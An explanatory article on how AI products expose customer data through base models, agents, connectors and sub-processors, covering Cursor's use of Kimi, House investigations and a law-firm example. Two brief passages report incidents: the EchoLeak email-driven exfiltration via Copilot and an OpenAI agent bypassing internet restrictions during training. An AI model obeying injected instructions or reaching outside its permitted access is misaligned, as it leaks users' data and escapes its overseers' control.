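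Cursor had a commercial reason to build on someone else's model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while paying for their models. A model of its own would make it less dependent on them. VentureBeat adds that Western developers offered few open-weight models powerful enough for the job.

There is no sign that Moonshot received customers' code through Composer 2. Cursor accessed Moonshot's Kimi model through Fireworks, an American hosting company, and Moonshot confirmed this was an authorised commercial arrangement. Cursor says none of its infrastructure is in China and it uses no Chinese company directly as a sub-processor. Both claims are consistent with its use of Kimi, because Moonshot does not run the model for Cursor.

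This also means that a customer who checked every name on Cursor's list would not have found Moonshot. The customer also needed to ask who trained the product's underlying model and what the vendor changed. Standard forms can allow vague answers. For example, Slack's *Data retention policy*, in its directory listing for Cursor's app, gives the models used as "OpenAI, Anthropic, XAI, Gemini, Cursor". "Cursor" is accurate as a brand name but does not help a customer who needs to avoid Chinese models.

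Some customers need to avoid certain base models. US law, for example, bars AI developed by DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems. A similar ban on Moonshot would be hard to enforce if products did not identify their base models. Further training may leave some of the original model's weaknesses in place. The US government's hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models do not show whether Kimi or Composer 2 were also vulnerable to hijacking.

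On 29 April two House committees opened an investigation into Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and the home-rental company Airbnb. In *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, Representative John Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collected from the two American firms. That risk is much lower for a model running on American servers. He also claimed that the models introduced hidden vulnerabilities. That concern is more relevant, but the announcement gives no example from either company's product.

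Airbnb had been open about using a Chinese model. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* quotes its chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap". Disclosure did not satisfy the committees, although it let Airbnb's customers know what they were using. By late July the committees had held what they called productive discussions with both companies and had sent a similar letter to the delivery company DoorDash, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

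Cursor promised to name the base model at its next launch. It kept using Kimi, which is also the base of Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. That article lists Cursor's additional training data as undisclosed, so customers know the base model but not all the data used to train it further.

### How AI agents add recipients

A customer using a simple chatbot can list in advance the companies that will receive a prompt, but an agent may choose some of the recipients during the task. For example, an agent fixing an error in a programmer's code might search the web for the error message, open a documentation page and have a second model review the fix. Each step can send part of the customer's code to another company.

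The agent may send more than its user expects. An error message can contain a file name, a customer's name or even a password. In Cursor, a separate model reads the user's message, the conversation and the current file to decide what to search for. The search company receives that query, including any confidential details the model put in it.

Outsiders can also influence who receives a system's data. Through the EchoLeak flaw, a stranger's email could cause Microsoft's Copilot to send private data to an unapproved server.

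An agent may also look for outside help that nobody intended it to have. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent queried an outside chatbot without authorisation during a training run, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### How administrators approve connected tools

Agents usually reach outside services through connectors, software that lets a model read from or act in another program, such as a calendar or a document store. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI publish directories of connectors they have reviewed. The review can catch a connector that requests far more access than it needs. But the connector often runs on its maker's servers, and the maker can change the software or switch suppliers after the review.

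In business accounts, an administrator can decide which connectors staff may use. An approved list is safer than a block list, which permits every new service until somebody blocks it. But staff have to wait for approval, and some may paste documents into a personal account instead. Cursor combines the two methods. Administrators can block particular models, and some models without zero retention stay off until an administrator turns them on.

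Narrow permissions limit the damage if an approved connector misbehaves. A lawyer could let an assistant read only one client's folder and not let it delete or send anything. Administrators also have to consider how permissions combine. An agent with one connector that can only read files and another that can only send email can send a confidential file to a stranger, even though each connector seems harmless alone.

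Logs record which user, agent and connector opened a file and when. They help an administrator investigate a leak and may reveal unusual activity, such as an assistant that opens 4,000 files at night. But the customer's log usually doesn't cover the connector's own systems, so it may show that the connector fetched a file but not what the connector's operator did with it.

### One document from a law firm

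Suppose a lawyer in Chicago asks an AI assistant which clauses would let a supplier end its contract with her client. The contract is a scan in her firm's document store. She has let the assistant open it through a connector operated by a separate company.

The connector fetches the contract. Because the pages are images, the connector's operator sends them to an outside model provider, whose model converts them into text. The connector then passes the text to the assistant's maker. The maker adds the lawyer's question and sends both to the frontier model, which writes the answer.

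| Party | What it sees | Who vetted it |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm | The whole contract and the answer | The client |
| Document store | The whole contract | The law firm |
| Connector's operator | The whole contract | The assistant's maker, for its directory; the firm's administrator |
| Model provider that converts the scan | Images of every page | The connector's operator only |
| Assistant's maker | The text, the question and the answer | The law firm |
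| Frontier model's developer | The text, the question and the answer | The assistant's maker; the firm saw its name on a list |

The client chose one law firm, and five other companies have now handled the contract. The law firm never vetted the company that converts the scan and may not know it exists. The assistant's maker might not list that company as a sub-processor either, because it works for the connector's operator. If DeepSeek's hosted service did the conversion, the contract would go to servers in China even though every company the firm had checked was American.

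The firm's administrator could have found the gap by asking the connector's operator for a list of its suppliers before approving the connector. The firm could also convert scans on its own computers, so the connector never needs the outside model. A zero-retention agreement between the assistant's maker and the frontier developer would not help, because it would not bind the company that converts the scans.

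The frontier developer has a similar problem. It knows the assistant's maker as a customer and may also know the law firm, but it cannot easily tell whether a request came from the lawyer, an agent following her instructions, or an agent misled by a hidden instruction.

### Standards for identifying agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to work on this last problem. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents and asked for public comments. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing login and permission standards to agents. The paper's questions include how to identify an agent, limit what it may do and trace its actions to the person who authorised them.

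In the law firm's case, an agent with its own identity could carry a permission that names the lawyer, covers one contract and expires after an hour. The document store could reject requests for any other file, and its log would record the agent's actions separately from the lawyer's. But the identity and permission control only who can fetch the contract. They don't determine which other companies the connector's operator sends its copy to.
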